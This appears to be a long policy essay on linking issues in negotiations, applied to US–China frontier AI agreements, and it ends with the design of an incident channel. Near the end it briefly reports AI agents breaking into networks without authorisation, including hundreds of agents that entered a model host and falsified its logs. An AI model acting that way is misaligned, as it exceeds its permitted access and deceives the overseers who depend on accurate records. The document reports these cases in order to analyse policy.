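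If the agreements are separate, the truce holds but the cap fails, because a government gains 3 by breaking the cap and loses only 2. Suppose instead that each government says it will end both agreements if the other breaks either. A government that means to cheat will then cheat on both at once, since it will lose both anyway. It would gain 3 + 1 = 4 and lose 2 + 3 = 5, so it keeps both. Linking the agreements protects the cap because the truce had more at stake than was needed to sustain it.

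Linking the agreements doesn't work for every value of *d*. The cap alone needs a *d* of at least 0.6, the truce alone needs only 0.25, and the two together need about 0.44. If *d* were 0.4, each government would gain by breaking the linked agreements, and the truce, which would have survived by itself, would collapse along with the cap. The two governments would do better to give up the cap and keep the truce.

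*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) developed this idea for companies that meet in several markets and want to keep prices high in all of them. In an example from *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998), two firms can collude in one market if *d* is at least 0.5, but they need about 0.707 in another, where each round lasts twice as long. By threatening to end collusion in both markets, they can sustain it in both with a *d* of only 0.618. Pooling changes nothing if the firms and markets are identical, because then no market has spare incentive to cooperate that could make up for a shortfall in another (Neubauer, 1999). Linking two otherwise unrelated AI agreements will not strengthen them if both are fragile; at least one must be an agreement that neither side is tempted to break.

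Using the surplus from one agreement to enforce another may also weaken the first. In the example, each agreement either holds or fails. Limão studies the more realistic case in which countries can cooperate to varying degrees, such as by choosing how far to lower tariffs and how heavily to tax pollution. If the two policies are unrelated, he finds that linking them strengthens cooperation on the one that was harder to enforce and weakens it on the one that was easier. Suppose tariffs are already at their ideal level, which is also as low as they can go before cheating becomes worthwhile. Raising them slightly does very little harm, but it reduces the temptation to cheat on trade. The countries can use that slack to enforce higher pollution taxes. Total welfare rises, but trade is less free. For AI, a government that uses the supply truce to protect a training cap may have to accept somewhat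 less trade in chips and minerals.

### When the threat stops working

Limão's result depends on assumptions that fit tariffs better than frontier AI. In his model, governments see what the other side did at the end of every round and can punish cheating forever. His *d* also combines a government's patience with the probability that the relationship will continue. A government that gives the next round a weight of 0.8 but sees only a 62.5 percent chance of it happening has a *d* of 0.5.

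A threat of permanent punishment is hard to believe because the punishment also hurts the state that imposes it. After a few years without chips or rare earths, both sides would be tempted to resume cooperation, and a government that expects this has less reason to fear the consequences of cheating. Limão acknowledges that renegotiation would usually make less cooperation possible, but he doubts that it would change how linked and separate agreements compare. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, also warn that such threats might not be easy to apply between states.

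Slow detection does more damage. If the other side takes two rounds to notice, the cheater in the linked example gains 4 now and another 4 next round, worth 2 today. Its losses start a round later, so they are worth 2.5 instead of 5. Cheating would therefore gain it 6 and lose it 2.5. A cap on training could easily have this delay, since outsiders can't see what a data centre is doing. Pooling would then fail unless the two states also agreed on verification.

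The result fails if one act of cheating wins the race outright, because the threat of punishment deters cheating only when the cheater will need something from the other side in later rounds. A state that had secretly built a decisive advantage would no longer need its rival's minerals, and its rival might be unable to withhold them. The rival would then have no way to punish it, however many issues the two sides had linked.

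Even a small chance of such a victory can make cheating worthwhile. Suppose that cheating on the linked agreements has a probability *x* of winning the race, that victory is worth an extra 20, and that the winner escapes all punishment. The expected gain from cheating is then 4 + 20*x*, and the expected loss from punishment is 5 × (1 − *x*). These are equal when *x* is 0.04, so a government that thinks its chance of winning is above 4 percent will cheat, even though the linked agreements would have deterred it without that prospect. A larger prize would lower this threshold.

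Whether frontier AI is a race of this kind is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja think the first state to automate AI research might escape its rivals' deterrence. If the lead stays at a few months and rivals keep catching up, cheating brings only a temporary advantage, and a state considering it still has to weigh later punishment. Pooled enforcement therefore works best for commitments such as testing or reporting, where cheating would bring a useful but not decisive advantage. It works least well for limits on the most dangerous training runs, which governments would most want to enforce.

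### Accidents that look like cheating

In Limão's model, governments can also tell whether the other side has cheated. But when an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the victim may be unable to tell whether a government sent it or it escaped from a badly designed test.

Thomas shows why this matters with an example of two firms that share two markets. In each market, there is a one-in-four chance that demand falls for reasons unrelated to cheating. A firm that sees its sales collapse can't rule out that its rival secretly cut prices, so it ends the collusion. If the markets are separate, the chance that collusion survives in both is 9 in 16, in only one 6 in 16, and in neither 1 in 16. If trouble in either market ends collusion in both, the chance that it survives in neither rises to 7 in 16, although nobody has cheated.

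Thomas admits that this strategy is too crude. If the firms punished each other only when both markets looked bad, a firm could cheat in one market and blame bad luck, relying on the other to look normal. He works out the firms' best strategies and finds that linking a market in which they observe everything to one in which they do not may bring no benefit. If the second market is noisy enough, linking them makes the firms worse off, because its frequent false alarms disrupt the market that was working.

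Chip deliveries are fairly easy to observe, but compliance with a training cap is not, so an agreement linking the two would resemble Thomas's mixed case. Governments have an advantage over his firms because they can ask each other what happened. An incident channel could keep an accident from ending a wider agreement, but only if it still works when the two sides accuse each other of cheating. That is a good reason not to suspend the channel as punishment.

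### Issues that affect one another

In the training example, the value of the cap did not depend on the truce. Many AI issues are more closely connected, which can make linkage more or less useful. Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, argues that linkage helps more when issues are substitutes, meaning that success on one makes success on the other less important.

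Suppose two governments share warnings about accidents and methods for containing AI agents. Either measure prevents most of the harm, so each would be worth 3 a round by itself, but the two together are worth only 4. Losing one therefore leaves a government only 1 a round worse off. If cheating on either measure brings 1.5 and *d* is 0.5, both agreements fail when each government punishes cheating only on the same issue. If cheating on one ends both, a cheater gains at most 3, by cheating on both at once, and loses 4, so both agreements hold. Linking can thus sustain two agreements that would both fail if enforced separately, which cannot happen when the value of each measure doesn't depend on the other.

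Limão finds the same effect for tariffs and pollution taxes if the pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and industries that compete with imports are not too powerful. He thinks linkage is unlikely to strengthen both policies in poor countries, because they may give pollution less weight.

The opposite happens when issues are complements, meaning each is worth more if the other succeeds. Records of chip sales and inspections of data centres might be an example, since inspectors need the records to know where to look, and the records are hard to trust without inspections. Suppose each is worth 1 alone and the two together are worth 4. Losing one reduces the total by 3, and then losing the other reduces it by only 1 more. If cheating on each brings 2.5, a government that cheats on both gains 5 and loses 4, so it cheats.

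Spagnolo suggests handing such issues to separate, independent national agencies. An agency that cared only about its own agreement would compare a gain of 2.5 with a loss of 3 and comply. The proposal works only if governments do not overrule these agencies. That is hard to imagine in either Washington or Beijing for inspections with military significance, but more plausible for technical work such as shared testing methods.

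### More than two states

Linkage can work differently when many states take part, because some can make agreements without the others. In *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni (2001) distinguish linkage, which leaves countries free to make agreements across several issues, from a tie-in, a rule that forbids agreements on one issue alone. In their examples, three countries trade with one another and suffer from one another's pollution.

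They find that a tie-in can help when the stakes in pollution are small compared with those in trade, and when a country outside a pollution agreement would still enjoy the cleaner air. A country that wants to trade then has to do its share on pollution. But a tie-in can also break up an otherwise stable agreement, which is more likely when cutting pollution is expensive and outsiders gain little from other countries' efforts. A country may then prefer to stay out of both trade and pollution agreements, and the tie-in prevents the others from responding with narrower agreements that would have made staying out less attractive.

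Their model assumes that agreements are binding, and its results come from examples with chosen numbers, so the results show what can happen more than how often it happens. The same danger could still arise with AI. A state without frontier developers might gladly exchange warnings but object to letting inspectors into its data centres. If it has to accept both or neither, it may choose neither, and other states would lose its warnings. A companion paper, Conconi's *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (2001), compares a rule that requires linkage, a rule that forbids punishment across issues, and a rule that leaves governments free to do either.

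According to Grabisch and colleagues, standard models predict that only two or three countries will join a climate agreement without additional incentives, because each would rather let others pay for cleaner air. Researchers have tried adding issue linkage, payments and punishments to these models to make the agreements larger. The prediction is less discouraging for frontier AI because so few states host the leading developers. An agreement between two of these states could cover most of the leading closed AI models, though it would do little about models that others copy or publish.

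### What favours linking and what favours separation

Rivalry makes the package harder to agree on. The arithmetic so far assumes that each government judges a deal only by its own gains, but it may also dislike its rival's gains. Suppose each subtracts a fraction *r* of what the other gets, in addition to the lost lead already counted in the leader's payoff. The package is then worth 2 − 4*r* to the leader, which turns negative once *r* passes 0.5. Warnings are worth 1 − *r* to each side, which stays positive as long as *r* is below 1. Issues with equal gains are therefore safer to negotiate separately.

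A package does have the advantage that governments can adjust its parts. If the leader sold only 70 percent of the chips and their effects shrank in proportion, it would get 2.6 and the follower 2.5. Both would accept this unless *r* were close to 1. When *r* is 1, each side counts the other's gain as an equal loss of its own, so no bargain can leave both better off.

Hidden information can also make packages fail. Only the leader knows whether it would lose 2 or 5 by selling chips. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the figure is 5. It can offer testing in return for chips, which the leader will accept only if its loss is 2, or add the promise to keep dangerous models closed, which the leader will accept in either case. The plain offer brings the follower 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average, and the more generous one brings it 2. So the follower makes the plain offer, and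 four times in ten the talks fail even though a deal would have helped both. The leader also has a reason to claim that its loss is 5 when it is 2, because the claim might win it the extra promise. Every added issue brings another private estimate, and Sebenius counts the need for information among the drawbacks of adding issues.

Each issue added to a deal also brings in people at home who can block the deal. If a package needs the approval of four bodies, such as a legislature and three ministries, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of approving it, the chance that all four approve is only 41 percent. An agreement on warnings that needed approval from just one body would have an 80 percent chance. Limão describes a similar problem in trade. If linkage raises tariffs to pay for cleaner production, consumers pay more for imported goods, and the losers may defeat a deal that benefits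 the country as a whole.

But an added issue can also bring in supporters. In the leading state, a powerful industry supports chip sales, but none supports testing foreign models. Companies that lobbied for export licenses might lobby for a testing agreement if it brought them the licenses. Linkage is most useful in domestic politics when it gives an influential group a reason to support a commitment that would otherwise benefit everyone only slightly.

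Finally, complicated talks take time and people. Going from two issues to five raises the number of trade-offs between pairs of issues from one to ten, and negotiators have to understand all of them to judge an offer. Tollison and Willett, by Vaaßen's account, thought linkage would be unattractive when there were many parties or many interests within each party. Delay is especially harmful for frontier AI, where open models may catch up in about half a year. Negotiators can save time and people by linking only the issues that cannot succeed alone, in this example testing and chips, and letting warnings begin while those talks continue.

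## What separate and linked negotiations have achieved

These calculations assume that each government knows what an issue is worth to it and acts on that knowledge. Real negotiators also have to deal with legislatures, lobbies and rival ministries. In past talks, these groups have sometimes mattered more than the state's overall strength.

### Disputes with Canada and Australia

If overall strength decided every issue, Canada would have lost nearly all its disputes with the United States. Nye (1974) tested this prediction in *Transnational Relations and Interstate Conflicts*, using disputes that reached the American president in the 1920s and 1930s and in the 1950s and 1960s. He collected references to Canada from the presidents' published papers, official bulletins and newspaper files, then removed matters on which the two governments' aims did not really conflict. For each remaining dispute,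 he judged which government's aims the outcome came closer to. About thirty current and former officials checked his descriptions and scores.

Between the world wars, the United States usually did better than Canada. In the 1950s and 1960s, outcomes were closer to Canada's aims about as often as they were to America's. Keohane and Nye made the same comparison for Australia, another rich, English-speaking ally with a small population. Australia did worse than Canada. It had fewer business and official ties to the United States, and it relied more visibly on American protection, so its leaders were more willing to make concessions for the sake of the alliance.

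Linkage helps explain the change in Canada's results. Nye found that before the war, the United States won several disputes by linking them to Canada's need for the American market. When Canada considered cutting off pulpwood exports in 1923, the US Secretary of State threatened "retaliation of a far-reaching nature". In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian plant had damaged farms in Washington State, and American officials stressed the connection between a settlement and a trade agreement. President Hoover worried little about retaliatory Canadian tariffs, partly because American companies could avoid them by building factories in Canada.

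After the war such threats became rarer. The two economies had become more integrated, so carrying out a threat against Canada would also have hurt American companies, whose lobbyists and allies in government would have resisted it. One author reported that Washington had tied a dispute to defence contracts in 1961, but Nye had difficulty confirming this in interviews. Canada also made some threats. One of its negotiators recalled that during talks on the car trade in the 1960s, they occasionally hinted that Canada might close its market as Mexico had.

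Those talks also show how companies can contribute to a bargain between governments. A Canadian minister bypassed General Motors' Canadian subsidiary and negotiated with its parent company in New York. Canada reportedly would not have signed the 1965 agreement without separate promises from the car makers. In a dispute over oil, refiners in the northern United States lobbied Washington on Canada's side because they wanted Canadian crude. Canada, the weaker side, gained leverage by finding people in the United States who shared its interest.

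The scores omit demands that Canada never made because it expected to lose, and they don't account for how each government's aims were formed. Canada relied on the United States for almost all its main intelligence estimates of military threats, so American officials could influence what it wanted before any dispute began. Different ministries also kept different tallies. US Treasury officials complained in the early 1970s that the Canadians always came out ahead. Canada and Australia were both US allies, so their results are weak evidence of how often China could expect to prevail.

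### Who changed the rules for money and the oceans

Keohane and Nye tested their models of power on money and the oceans, whose rules had changed several times since 1920. The best model depended on the subject.

The issue-structure model, which holds that power within an issue determines the outcome, explains the monetary events of 1971 well. The postwar rules required the United States to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price, and it was running short of gold. It was still the most powerful state in monetary affairs, since others held its currency and sold to its market, but the rules limited how it could use that power. In August 1971, Nixon stopped the exchange and put a 10 percent surcharge on imports. He lifted the surcharge in December, after the other main economies had agreed to raise the value of their currencies. Linking trade to money worked within four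 months because the United States had leverage on both issues and asked for something the others could deliver quickly.

The same model explained the rules for the oceans poorly. The naval powers wanted narrow coastal waters with open seas beyond them, and their fleets remained far stronger than anyone else's. Yet from the 1960s the rules moved toward the coastal states, which wanted control of fish and minerals up to 200 miles from shore. Keohane and Nye explained this with a model in which influence comes from votes, coalitions and control of the agenda inside international organisations. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, a country with no navy had the same vote as the United States. It was also hard to use warships against a friendly country's fishing patrols. Iceland, which has no army, won its last fishing dispute with Britain in 1976 after threatening to close a NATO base.

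Negotiations over frontier AI resemble those over money more than those over the oceans. The states that host the leading developers can agree among themselves, and a majority vote in the United Nations would not require them to admit inspectors. Votes matter more in the talks on autonomous weapons, where many states want a rule and could write one without the largest powers.

### Did linkage open farm markets?

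A few disputes can show how linkage works but not how often it succeeds. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, analysed 267 cases from 1970 to 1999 in which the United States asked Japan or the European Union to open its farm markets. Farmers in both places were well organised and strongly opposed to opening them. Each case covered one product in one negotiation, and Davis graded the result as no, minor or major liberalisation.

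She also graded how firmly each negotiation tied farming to industry or services, on a scale from 0 to 3. Talks on farm goods alone scored 0, and loosely connected talks scored 1. The Tokyo Round of world trade talks in the 1970s scored 2 because countries could choose among its ten agreements. A score of 3 went mainly to the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994, in which governments had to accept or reject everything together. The political scientist Leonard Schoppa, in *Agricultural Trade*, likewise describes farming as a side issue in the Tokyo Round.

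For Japan, going from no linkage to the strongest kind raised the estimated chance of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points, give or take 11, with other factors held at their averages. American threats of retaliation raised it by up to 38 points, but their effect depended on how secure Japan's ruling party was. When the United States made a specific threat, the chance of major liberalisation was 15 percent if the party held 40 percent of seats in the lower house, and 74 percent if it held 60 percent. Davis found no such dependence for linkage, which gave politicians something to show voters in return.

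Linkage worked by bringing other industries into the debate over farming. When the head of the trade organisation combined all the draft agreements into a single text in December 1991, Japan's export association endorsed it at once and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. Two years later, Japan lifted its ban on rice imports. At looser talks among Pacific countries in 1998, businesses stayed largely silent, and Japan refused even a small concession on fish.

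However, one single-issue method did almost as well as linkage. When a trade panel ruled that a Japanese policy broke the rules, the chance of major liberalisation rose from about 28 to 93 percent. Politicians could present the concession as obedience to international law, which was easier to defend than giving in to Washington. Rulings had no significant effect in Europe, where linkage also helped. A separate negotiation can therefore succeed against strong opposition in some places if both sides accept a judge. Frontier AI has no agreed body of rules and no judge whose ruling Washington and Beijing would accept.

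The 70-point figure is probably less certain than it looks. About 21 of the Japanese cases come from the Uruguay Round, so the highest grade of linkage largely describes one negotiation, and anything else unusual about those years could be mistaken for an effect of linkage. When the model leaves out the panel rulings, the linkage coefficient falls by more than half but remains statistically significant. The published article, *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004), supports the statistics with case studies that trace how linkage changed which groups lobbied and who made policy. The case studies are perhaps the better evidence because they show the exporters acting as the theory predicts.

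### Trade offers in alliance talks

In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied European negotiations over military alliances from 1860 to 1945. Treaty collections include only talks that succeeded, so he searched diplomatic histories for those that failed. A larger count, starting in 1815, includes 308 negotiations, of which 181 ended in an alliance.

Poast used a method called matching to compare talks in which one side offered trade cooperation with similar talks in which nobody did. He matched them on factors including the size of the armed forces, the number of states involved and whether a major crisis was under way. An offer of trade cooperation raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points, according to his doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. But historians may not have recorded every offer made in talks that failed. After allowing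 for this, with some assumptions about which offers were missing, Poast put the effect at no more than 23 points.

Few governments made such offers. Trade came up in only 12 of the 308 negotiations, and at least one of those, in which Britain asked Spain to open its colonies to trade in return for help against rebels, took place before 1860, so the estimate rests on at most eleven offers. The rarity also suggests that linkage has drawbacks that the successes don't show, such as opposition at home and the work of carrying out the extra promise.

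For 1815 to 1859, an offer of trade is estimated to have made agreement 51 percentage points less likely, though the sample is so small that the figure means little. Poast plausibly explains the lack of benefit by noting that free-trade agreements became an accepted part of European diplomacy only with the 1860 treaty between Britain and France. Before then, the British campaigner Richard Cobden had complained that urging free trade on foreigners only made them suspect England's motives. A concession helps only if the government receiving it values it, and Washington met similar suspicion when it offered China the H200 chip.

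Trade promises also seem to have made alliances sturdier. The dissertation examined buffer states, which lie between two recent enemies and are especially likely to be invaded. Those whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and fewer betrayals by allies than other buffer states. This fits the idea of pooled enforcement, because an ally that broke its military promise would also risk its trade. But countries may trade most with allies they already value and would defend anyway.

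### Negotiators choose when to link

That objection applies to both statistical studies, because governments choose when to link issues. Suppose that talks between friendly governments succeed 80 percent of the time and other talks 50 percent, regardless of what anyone offers. If only friendly governments offer trade, linkage will seem to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points even though it has no effect. Conversely, if governments offer trade only when talks are going badly, the offers will look less useful than they are. The political scientist James Morrow has suggested that linkage can also fail because the other side may read an offer as a sign of weakness and hold out for more.

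Matching removes only the differences that a researcher can measure. Two pairs of states may have equal armies and face the same crisis, yet one pair may want an alliance far more than the other. This is less of a problem in Davis's cases, because the agenda of a trade round is fixed years before negotiators settle the terms for any particular product. Still, governments chose to start the round and chose which complaints to take to a panel.

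Both studies also concern states that were allies or were considering an alliance. Poast argues that if linkage works in alliance talks, where a state's survival may be at stake, it should work in most negotiations. Yet prospective allies usually share an enemy, so each gains when the other grows stronger, whereas the United States and China each see the other's gains in AI as a danger. The evidence that linkage helps hold a coalition together is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps rivals reach agreement.

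### Détente and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tried linkage on a rival, the Soviet Union. Two weeks after taking office in 1969, Nixon told his senior ministers that Moscow could not expect cooperation in one field while it caused crises in others. He delayed talks on strategic missiles in the hope that Moscow would help end the war in Vietnam. It did not, and the talks opened that November anyway. The threat to withhold the talks was weak because the United States wanted them too.

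The Soviet leaders faced a similar choice in May 1972, when Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before he was due in Moscow for a summit. They could have cancelled in protest, but they went ahead because they wanted what the summit would bring. The two sides signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Both governments had found the arms talks too valuable to give up over Vietnam.

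Trade looked more promising as leverage, since the Soviet Union needed it more than the United States did. In October 1972 the United States promised to seek normal tariff rates for Soviet goods, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay $722 million toward its wartime debts. But Congress had to approve the lower tariffs. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny them to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union had just imposed a heavy tax on educated emigrants, many of them Jews.

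The pressure helped at first. The Soviet government stopped collecting the tax in 1973, while the amendment was before Congress, and about 35,000 Jews left that year. But it was less willing to make a formal, public promise about what it considered an internal matter. Congress passed the amendment, along with a tight limit on government-backed loans that made the American offer less valuable. The Soviet government cancelled the trade agreement soon after the amendment became law in January 1975, and Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 that year. Emigration rose to about 51,000 in 1979, although the law had not changed, and fell sharply when relations broke down over Afghanistan.

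Nixon and Kissinger had meant trade as a reward for Soviet restraint abroad, but Congress used it to seek freer emigration. The new demand came after Moscow thought it had a deal, and it showed that an American president could not guarantee what he offered. A deal linking AI tests to chip sales would be open to the same problem. Members of Congress who wanted something else from Beijing, on Taiwan or human rights for example, could make it a condition of the sales. The danger is smaller if the president can license the sales without new legislation, but the next president can easily withdraw a promise that rests on a licence.

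### Medium-range missiles, with and without missile defence

The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) allow a nearly direct comparison of linked and separate negotiations, because the same two leaders failed to settle the issue as part of a package and then settled it separately. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to remove these missiles, which had a range of up to 5,500 kilometres, from Europe and to allow each side 100 warheads elsewhere. They also discussed halving their long-range arsenals. Gorbachev would accept these terms only if Reagan confined his missile-defence programme to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

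In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate medium-range missiles separately from the rest of the package. That December he and Reagan signed a treaty banning the whole class, including shorter-range missiles that had not been central at Reykjavik. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with each side inspecting the other.

The Soviet Union gained from the treaty even without a concession on missile defence, because some of the American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Gorbachev was therefore holding back a deal he wanted himself, while Reagan valued his defence programme more than anything the package offered him. Some Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, argued that the programme would never work well enough to justify delaying the other agreements. Once the Soviet leadership accepted this view, it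 had little to lose by separating the issues.

The INF treaty shows that a single-issue agreement can require real sacrifice, although the promises about human control of nuclear weapons did not. Each side gave up missiles it had paid for and accepted intrusive inspections. The American leverage also came from missiles. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new ones in Europe while offering to negotiate, and when the first arrived in late 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The treaty took another four years, but by then each side had missiles to trade.

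Linkage at Reykjavik may still have helped by showing both leaders how far the other would go, which a later deal could build on. Like other narrow agreements between two parties, the treaty did not bind other countries, so China remained free to build the missiles it banned. By the time the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, American officials were also complaining about China's missiles.

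### Trade rules and money in the Montreal Protocol

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly those used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have benefited from a healthier ozone layer without cutting its own use or production, and factories might have moved there to escape the limits. The treaty therefore required members to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside it, and members later banned exports to those countries too. A country could escape these bans by joining, without separate negotiations.

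Developing countries got ten extra years to comply with the treaty, but China and India held out for help with the cost before joining. In 1990 the treaty's members created a fund to pay for the change to safer chemicals. It would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined the treaty. Both had joined by 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

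The trade ban and the Jackson–Vanik amendment both made trade conditional on conduct, but the ban was easier to accept because it applied to every country equally, covered the chemicals causing the damage, and had terms that governments knew before deciding whether to join. The fund also gave poorer states a reason to join besides the threat of losing trade.

Linkage's contribution to the cuts themselves is harder to determine. The United States expected health benefits far greater than its costs, and the large chemical companies soon developed substitutes. Many countries would probably have reduced the chemicals without a trade ban. The ban's main effect was probably on states that cared little about the ozone layer but did not want to lose suppliers and customers.

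A similar rule for frontier AI might require members to sell advanced chips only to countries whose large data centres met agreed safety standards. That could persuade states that need to import chips to join, but it would do much less to persuade China or the United States, because each makes its own chips or controls something the other needs. It also could not stop a country outside the agreement from downloading an open-weight model.

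### What carries over to frontier AI

The clearest lesson for AI is that states should avoid withholding an agreement worth having on its own to gain concessions on another issue. Nixon could not make a threat to do this believable in the missile talks, and Gorbachev lost a year by trying it. A threat to withhold incident warnings to obtain chips would have the same weakness.

The cases differ more in what could make a demanding commitment possible. Japanese exporters could get what they wanted from the Uruguay Round only if their government also made concessions on farming, so they lobbied for the whole package. American chip makers can more easily lobby for export licences directly, as Nvidia did for its H20 chips. Linkage would win these companies' support only if Washington refused to grant the licences separately.

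Private developers complicate single-issue agreements too. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy missiles that their governments owned, but the most capable AI models belong mostly to companies. The 1965 car agreement is a better guide for AI, because Canada sought promises from the manufacturers as well as from the US government. A government negotiating over AI might want written commitments from its rival's developers, though these would mean little unless the rival's government was able and willing to enforce them.

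A larger difference is that AI changes faster than treaties are negotiated. The Uruguay Round lasted more than seven years and the INF talks lasted six, while open models now catch up with closed ones in about half a year. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals already listed without requiring every legislature to ratify a new treaty, and they began doing so within three years. An AI agreement could update its tests in the same way, but limits on training would be harder to adjust because each change might help one rival more than the other.

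Finally, outsiders could check whether the parties kept most of these bargains. Tariffs are public, chemical production leaves records, inspectors can watch a missile being cut up, and the number of emigrants leaving the Soviet Union was easy to estimate. An AI agreement can be harder to check, even when it is linked to other issues, because a secretly trained model may leave no comparable trace and its owner can keep a copy after agreeing to delete it.

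## The US–China AI talks, 2024 to 2026

The AI agreements between the United States and China are modest compared with a treaty that destroyed missiles. The two countries have set up a dialogue, promised to warn each other about incidents and made a few general statements about human control. They agreed most of this within two months in the autumn of 2026, while the same officials were negotiating over tariffs and rare earths. This gave the two governments ample opportunity to link AI to trade.

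### Geneva and Beijing

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023, they agreed that their officials should talk about AI. Those officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, who wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems. China sent mainly diplomats, led by the head of the foreign ministry's North America department, and they pressed the Americans on export controls. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

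The Geneva talks are the closest China has come in public to linking AI safety to chips. China complained there about US export controls, but it is not publicly known to have offered anything in return for easing them, such as tests of its own models. The delegations were also badly matched, with engineers facing diplomats who could not explain how laboratories test models. The engineers had no power to license chip exports, so neither group could do much with the other's questions.

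Donald Trump revived the talks during his state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, when he and Xi announced a dialogue on AI. American officials said that chips had not been a major topic. Even so, Beijing wanted to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls, according to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

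The leaders also made no specific agreement on rare earths, according to Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper. The White House said only that China would address American concerns about shortages, naming yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. The leaders did set up a trade board and an investment board. Each government left the other's strongest chokepoint largely unchanged, and neither gave up anything for the AI dialogue.

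An early analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. Their caution looked justified over the next four months, when no formal round of AI talks took place.

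### AI joins the trade talks

In early September, two people familiar with the preparations told Reuters that the governments planned to discuss AI safety in the middle of the month. According to a summary in Chinese Press, a Canadian newspaper, these would be the first formal talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. On 7 September, Xinhua quoted Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning as saying only that the two sides were in contact about AI.

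Bessent already ran the trade negotiations with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and the two men added AI to them. They met on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of the consultations on economic and trade issues. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

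Putting economic officials in charge changed what the two countries could bargain over. Neither delegation in Geneva was well placed to exchange chip licences for safety tests. Bessent and He discussed tariffs, minerals and AI at the same meeting, and they would meet again whatever happened on AI. They were less well equipped to design an alert system, which depends on technical details that trade negotiators rarely handle.

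Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

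The trade results were somewhat more concrete. China pledged to buy American coal. According to Mint, Bessent said the trade truce would be extended by two months from 10 November, to about 10 January 2027. The new Board of Trade would recommend lower tariffs on goods worth up to $30 billion in each direction, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026), so the tariff cuts themselves would be worth far less. Talks on rare earths continued.

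In the AI talks, each government took care to protect its wider position. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, but kept calling the forum the China–US AI Dialogue.

The two governments still disagreed over who should write the rules. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked whether China was changing course, since it had long favoured broad multilateral rules and the new arrangement looked closer to the narrow American approach. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, did not answer directly but repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and said China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026). On the American side, Michael Kratsios welcomed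 the dialogue but insisted that it must not "drift toward global governance". Both governments could accept an incident channel because it did not commit them to either view.

### How an incident channel would work

Some commentators compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Setting up the connection is easier than making it useful. A warning helps only if a company reports what happened, its government judges the event serious enough to pass on, and someone on the other side understands the message and acts on it.

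Paul Triolo told VOA that companies have to report incidents first. But even a strict reporting law helps only after the developer has noticed the incident. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese company, an instant hotline between Washington and Beijing would still have delivered the warning a week late.

The government then needs a threshold for deciding whether to notify the other. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. The American proposal referred to threats to national security. These tests would often lead to different decisions,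 as three examples show. The first two resemble the incidents in Australia and at Hugging Face, except that the American agent's victim is in China.

| Event | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | National security threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters closed parts of a health statistics service but apparently reaches no patient records | Notify | Do not notify | Probably do not notify |
| Hundreds of agents break into a company that hosts AI models and falsify its logs | Notify | Unclear | Unclear |
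| An agent's cyberattack shuts down a hospital | Notify | Notify | Unclear |

The access test is the easiest to apply, but it could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them closely. A test based on national security leaves more to the sender's judgement, so a government that wants to keep an accident quiet can always decide that it did not meet the test.

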